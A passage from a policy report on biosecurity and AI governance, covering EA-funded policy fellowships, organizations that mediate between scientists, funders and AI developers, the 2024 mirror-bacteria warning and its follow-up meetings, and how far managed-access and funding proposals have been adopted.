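Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the program had no policy goals, didn't test applicants' beliefs about AI risk and didn't send fellows to particular offices. He wouldn't say how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. A spokesperson for Open Philanthropy said it had played no active role in choosing or placing fellows. However, according to a 2022 document, the program would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, while also valuing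 "ideological diversity". Several congressional offices said that senior staff supervised the fellows or that senators made their own decisions.

A later Politico article, reposted as *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, was harsher. One biosecurity researcher called EA's growth in Washington "an epic infiltration". Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers, called EA a "cult" and said her superiors at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had repeatedly pressed researchers to emphasize catastrophic risks in order to win Open Philanthropy grants. The center replied that its work on large-scale threats began long before its first Open Philanthropy grant in 2016. Open Philanthropy's chief executive said people had dismissed its pandemic work as speculative before COVID-19.

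Some of the critics asked for anonymity because EA-linked funders supported their organizations. Their fear of speaking openly makes it hard to know how widespread the criticism is, just as secrecy about threats makes it hard to judge the risk. Most of the published objections were about money and the neglect of AI's current harms, so they are only weak evidence that EA lost credibility over information hazards.

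The controversy doesn't seem to have greatly limited where Horizon can place fellows. By late 2025 it had placed nine in Republican congressional offices, six in Democratic ones, and others at the White House and the conservative Heritage Foundation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Horizon said its donors and fellows spanned the political spectrum, and a person close to it said some fellows were skeptical of EA. But another foundation run by the couple who finance Open Philanthropy had given it $11.8 million in 2023. Critics had also shifted some of their attention from licenses for AI companies to controls on chip exports. A listing for the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* still advertised placements in AI and biotechnology and a community of more than 85 fellows and alumni.

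### Biologists, government and training

Both supporters and critics told Politico that EA-funded fellows had spread because Washington had so few staff who understood technology. Zwetsloot said he hoped programs like Horizon would eventually be unnecessary. These accounts don't show how many biologists turn down government jobs because of secrecy rules. The closest measurement is the older survey of American life scientists, which mainly covered how dual-use concerns had changed their research.

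Biologists may also stay away because few people try to interest them. *Laboratory biorisk management needs more social scientists* says most biosafety and biosecurity training teaches technical skills, such as decontaminating equipment. Little of it aims to persuade scientists to use those skills when nobody is watching, or to think about how someone might misuse their work.

Fellowships can bring the groups together. One of the 15 people in Open Philanthropy's first class of fellows had worked at the National Academies and took a placement at the Johns Hopkins center. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports that every fellow who had finished Horizon's program stayed in policy or public service. However, the page was encouraging donations, and people who apply for a policy fellowship probably already wanted a policy career.

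Snyder-Beattie, who was recruiting for several senior positions at the time, estimated in his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours that fewer than 100 people worked full-time on strategies for the worst biological catastrophes. Secrecy may contribute to the shortage, but so may a lack of jobs. A course could test the effect of secrecy by sending half of its prospective students a concrete account of a well-known threat, such as the Soviet program, and the other half its usual general description. If many more biologists enrolled after reading the concrete account, organizers would have a reason to be more specific about threats that are already public.

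## Organizations that mediate between the communities

Few people can talk easily with virologists, security officials, EA funders and AI developers, so a handful of organizations do much of the work of bringing these groups together. Most of these organizations depend partly on funding from one of the groups.

### What makes a mediator work

The political scientist David Guston developed the idea of a boundary organization while studying how governments use science. *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (Guston, Clark and colleagues, 2000) sets out three conditions for such an organization. It helps produce things that both sides can use for their own purposes. People from both sides take part, often with professional staff who mediate between them. It also answers separately to each side.

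American county farm advisers show how the last condition works. An elected local committee helps set an adviser's priorities and can recommend firing the adviser, but the employer is a university. An adviser who neglects either the farmers or the scientists will therefore get into trouble. Farmers and scientists both help build computer models of the local water supply, and neither group would trust a model that the other had built alone.

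The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, had to win over two sides that were openly hostile. In the late 1970s the US Environmental Protection Agency didn't trust the car industry's research, and the science behind the agency's rules was highly controversial. Each side agreed to pay half of the institute's budget, or about $3 million. The sponsors approve the board's members, but the board acts independently. One committee chooses the research and another reviews it, and the institute publishes the criticism along with the results.

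Even a trusted mediator can be slow or lose its funding. A 1993 review found that the institute's research was good but not relevant or timely enough. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, had earned respect by answering to both parties, but a new Republican majority closed it in 1995 to save money. Guston and colleagues were checking whether real institutions fit the idea, so their cases don't prove that meeting the three conditions makes a mediator succeed.

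### Five mediators and their funders

| Organization | Known sources of money | Whom it answers to | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), biosecurity program | Donors, including Sentinel Bio | Its own board | Managed-access framework, Bio Funders Compact |
| International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) | Founders Pledge, a Microsoft endowment | Its own board | DNA screening software, custody of restricted data |
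| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | Grants, including large ones from Coefficient Giving | Its university | Policy advice and research |
| US National Academies | Sponsors of each project, often federal agencies | Elected scientists and sponsors | Expert reports and workshops |
| Frontier Model Forum | AI companies | Its member companies | Reporting standards, research funding |

None of the five has two distrustful sides paying equal shares.

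*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) is NTI's main proposal for AI. Developers would control access more tightly for riskier tools. Only validated users would get the tools that add to biosecurity risk, and NTI wants safeguards that users can't easily remove. That would be hard to combine with open weights. Carter and Butchello drew on interviews with more than 20 experts and got comments from Anthony Gitter, who favors "open science by default", and from Toby Webster of Sentinel Bio, which paid for the work. At the Health Effects Institute, a separate committee would have published its own critique of the report.

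NTI also tries to influence research before it starts. In June 2024 it launched the Bio Funders Compact with the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development. NTI's *Bio Funders Compact* (2024) commits funders to reviewing the safety and security of research before and after they fund it, and to putting a person or team in charge of these reviews. Each funder writes its own plan for doing this. The other founding signatories were Sentinel Bio and the Global Health Security Fund, according to NTI's *International Bio Funders Compact to Integrate Biosecurity into Life Science Research Funding*.

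IBBIS, which holds the restricted toxin data from Microsoft's paper in *Science*, began as an NTI project and became an independent organization, based in Geneva, in February 2024. Its executive director, Piers Millett, co-wrote the 2018 paper on information hazards in biotechnology. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, reports that IBBIS started with a $3 million grant from Founders Pledge, a charity with EA ties that advises entrepreneurs on giving. IBBIS therefore has both EA-linked and AI-industry money. It also comes closest to Guston's first condition, because biologists, editors and security-minded reviewers all accepted its way of storing the data.

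The Johns Hopkins center has faced the sharpest public criticism over money, from Nancy Connell, who complained about pressure to win EA grants. The center says its work on large-scale threats began before it received any of those grants. Its leaders also take sides. In *Response to OSTP RFI on Policies for Oversight of DURC and P3CO*, Inglesby, Cicero and colleagues (2023) advised the White House on the rules for dangerous research. They signed as individuals, alongside Marc Lipsitch and other critics of gain-of-function work. A virologist could reasonably see the center as a participant in that dispute rather than a mediator.

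The Frontier Model Forum answers only to AI companies, so it is closer to a trade association than a boundary organization. It also helps fund outside research, such as a trial with 153 novices.

The National Academies fit Guston's description best, because scientists elect the members and the government commissions much of the work. Like the Health Effects Institute, they have trouble with timing. The AI-designed bacteriophages made one finding in the Academies' March 2025 report out of date within about six months.

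### The mirror-life warning

The most successful recent attempt to bring the groups together concerned mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical. Many biological molecules have a left-handed and a right-handed form, and all known life builds its DNA from one form and its proteins from the other. A mirror bacterium would swap the two forms. Immune systems recognize many invaders by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it.

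In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest daring projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria became a favorite (Ornes, 2026, *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, MIT Technology Review). John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute recalled that everybody there thought the idea was "cool" and that nobody specialized in immunology or infectious disease. The foundation then awarded $3 million to a team that hoped to build mirror cells. Biochemists Kate Adamala and Michael Kay had hoped to help create mirror life but later changed their minds, according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*.

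Chemists at Purdue University had publicly pointed out the danger after another team made the first mirror-image protein in 1992, and Wired mentioned it in 2010. But synthetic biologists didn't know how large the chemists' mirror molecules had become, and chemists didn't know how close biologists were to building cells from scratch.

Open Philanthropy, an EA funder, helped connect them. In 2019 it began funding Kevin Esvelt's research on biosecurity, including mirror life. In February 2022 Esvelt described his fears over dinner to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman took the question to ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists, who couldn't reassure him either. By early 2024 a larger group, including Adamala, was asking experts to disprove the claim that mirror cells would threaten human existence. Relman and a scientist from Open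 Philanthropy visited Glass, who started "feeling ill" as they went through the arguments.

Bakerlee and Alexanian would recognize these private conversations among trusted people. But the group was looking for someone who could prove it wrong, and kept bringing in people from other fields. In the second half of 2024 it briefed the White House, defense officials, science funders, the United Nations and several governments. Glass said the group reached the Chinese government indirectly and was "trying to not blindside anybody".

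*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) made the warning public in *Science* that December, alongside a 299-page technical report. Its 38 authors included Glass, Kay, Relman, Esvelt, Tom Inglesby and two Nobel laureates. They said nobody should create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that it would be safe, but wanted research on mirror molecules for medicine to continue.

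Publishing the risks of mirror bacteria gave the idea to anyone who might want such a weapon, but silence would have left well-meaning scientists working toward the organism. A forum post, *Biological risk from the mirror world*, argued that the threat was avoidable "only if we have common knowledge of it". It also estimated that mirror bacteria were at least ten years away, which left time to discuss rules in public. That reasoning is weaker for a danger that a skilled person could create next month.

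### Objections and open meetings

Some scientists thought the alarm was premature. Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas told Scientific American that mirror bacteria would compete poorly with natural ones, and later ranked the threat "about position 382 on my list". Others pointed out that some natural sugars come in both mirror-image forms and that immune systems recognize both. This is a reason to test how immune systems respond to mirror molecules, which scientists can do without making a living mirror cell.

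Ting Zhu, whose laboratory at Westlake University in China makes mirror molecules, raised a more practical objection. *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?* (Zhu, 2025), a commentary in *Nature*, calls for an effort to bridge the divided views. Zhu distinguishes mirror molecules from mirror life, which he considers far beyond present science. The hardest case is the mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machinery cells use to make proteins. Adamala would stop there because she thinks the remaining steps to a living cell would be fairly easy. Zhu wants to develop mirror ribosomes because they might produce useful drugs. Both positions are reasonable, and which is right depends on how hard those remaining steps are.

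The authors co-founded the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund to support further discussion. Its funders include Coefficient Giving, Founders Pledge and the Sloan Foundation, which supports scientific research and gave $30,000 in 2024. Meetings followed in Britain, France, the Netherlands and the US. In October 2025 more than 125 people, including biosafety officers, ethicists and congressional staff, met in Washington. The Fund and an NIH grant paid for that meeting. The Centre for Global Science and Epistemic Justice describes it in *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025).

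The Fund also requested and sponsored a National Academies workshop, where the Fund's director gave opening remarks. The Academies chose the planning committee, but a skeptic could object that the people who issued the warning also paid for the discussion of it. Splitting the cost with companies that develop mirror-molecule drugs would have been closer to the Health Effects Institute's model.

By 2026, Sloan and several other funders had said they would not pay for research aimed at creating mirror life. A UNESCO committee called for a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and in March 2026 the UN secretary-general's scientific advisers published a brief on the risks. Governments were still learning the basics in November 2026, when RAND published Glickstein (2026), *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, to give officials a common set of facts to start from.

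### The Spirit of Asilomar

Two months after the *Science* warning, the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy, who co-wrote it, and the historian Luis Campos helped host a much broader group of about 300 people at Asilomar for the 50th anniversary of the 1975 conference. *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (Cobb, 2025) describes a crowd from six continents that included social scientists, policymakers, journalists, Indigenous people, activists and a dance company. About a fifth were younger researchers. Even so, civil society groups challenged the meeting's democratic legitimacy, and one younger participant complained that most people there effectively worked in biotechnology, according to GMWatch, a group critical of genetic engineering.

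Participants drafted separate "entreaties", as the organizers didn't seek a single statement. The 27 that won support from at least 10% of attendees, or about 30 people, became public.

More than 100 researchers endorsed the entreaty on AI, which called for safeguards inside AI tools, better screening of DNA orders, and several levels of access to data or models depending on risk. Many of these safeguards don't exist yet or lack adequate testing, according to the abstract (Bromberg, *3.1 Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Biotechnology*). Participants disagreed about the danger but could still support the same precautions. Russ Altman of Stanford, who helped lead the AI discussions, doubted that AI would help people make bioweapons because "there are way easier ways to wreak havoc", but he signed the entreaty and later co-wrote the *Science* proposal to restrict some pathogen data.

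The AI entreaty proposed tools for handling information hazards but did not settle when someone should withhold an idea. One tool was "selective revelation", which would keep confidential records of orders for DNA and other biological molecules. The group working on data access struggled to reconcile open science with the risk of misuse. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* describes an example from the group's discussions, in which the developers of the model Evo 2 had left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Within a month, a user had added such data and posted the altered model online.

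The meeting also largely avoided the quarrel over gain-of-function research, although Cobb says the organizers had raised it. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, who writes for the campaign group Biosafety Now, was scathing in *Spineless. Again*. He called mirror life "an easy target" because leading researchers had already described its dangers in *Science* and NIH's leaders hadn't taken a position on it beforehand. He contrasted this danger, perhaps a decade away, with the altered flu viruses already in laboratory freezers. Paul Friedrichs, a participant who had run President Biden's pandemic office, asked people to highlight the promise of biotechnology because the Trump administration was cutting science budgets. Wain-Hobson took this as a request to play down the risks.

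### Who has adopted the proposals

| Proposal | Who has adopted it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted access to Microsoft's toxin data | *Science* and IBBIS | In use for one paper |
| Bio Funders Compact | Four founding signatories | Voluntary |
| Refusing to fund mirror life | Sloan and several other funders | In use |
| Moratorium on mirror cells | Recommended by a UNESCO committee | Not binding |
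| NTI's managed access for biological AI tools | No known large-scale adopter | Proposal |
| Levels of access to pathogen data | No known government | Proposal |

The mirror-life effort has the best record, but Wain-Hobson is right that it was an easier case. The scientists who issued the warning know of nobody still trying to make mirror bacteria, so funders gave up very little. Managed access would require hundreds of laboratories to change how they release their work, and most university promotion committees wouldn't give researchers credit for a restricted model.

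The Compact began without the big public funders, and its second forum, in May 2025, was for nongovernmental organizations. A security promise from NIH would affect far more biologists than one from Sentinel Bio. In April 2026 EBRC, a consortium of engineering biologists, was still asking the US government to build a managed-access system for its own biological data. It argued that combining federal datasets without access controls would give attackers a single target.

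AI companies have moved faster with their own products. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind offer vetted access that resembles NTI's framework, but the companies set the terms. Sentinel Bio funded the framework and signed the Compact, so it could test the framework on a smaller scale. It could make managed access a condition of its grants for the riskiest tools, pay the hosting costs, and publish how many researchers apply and how many give up.
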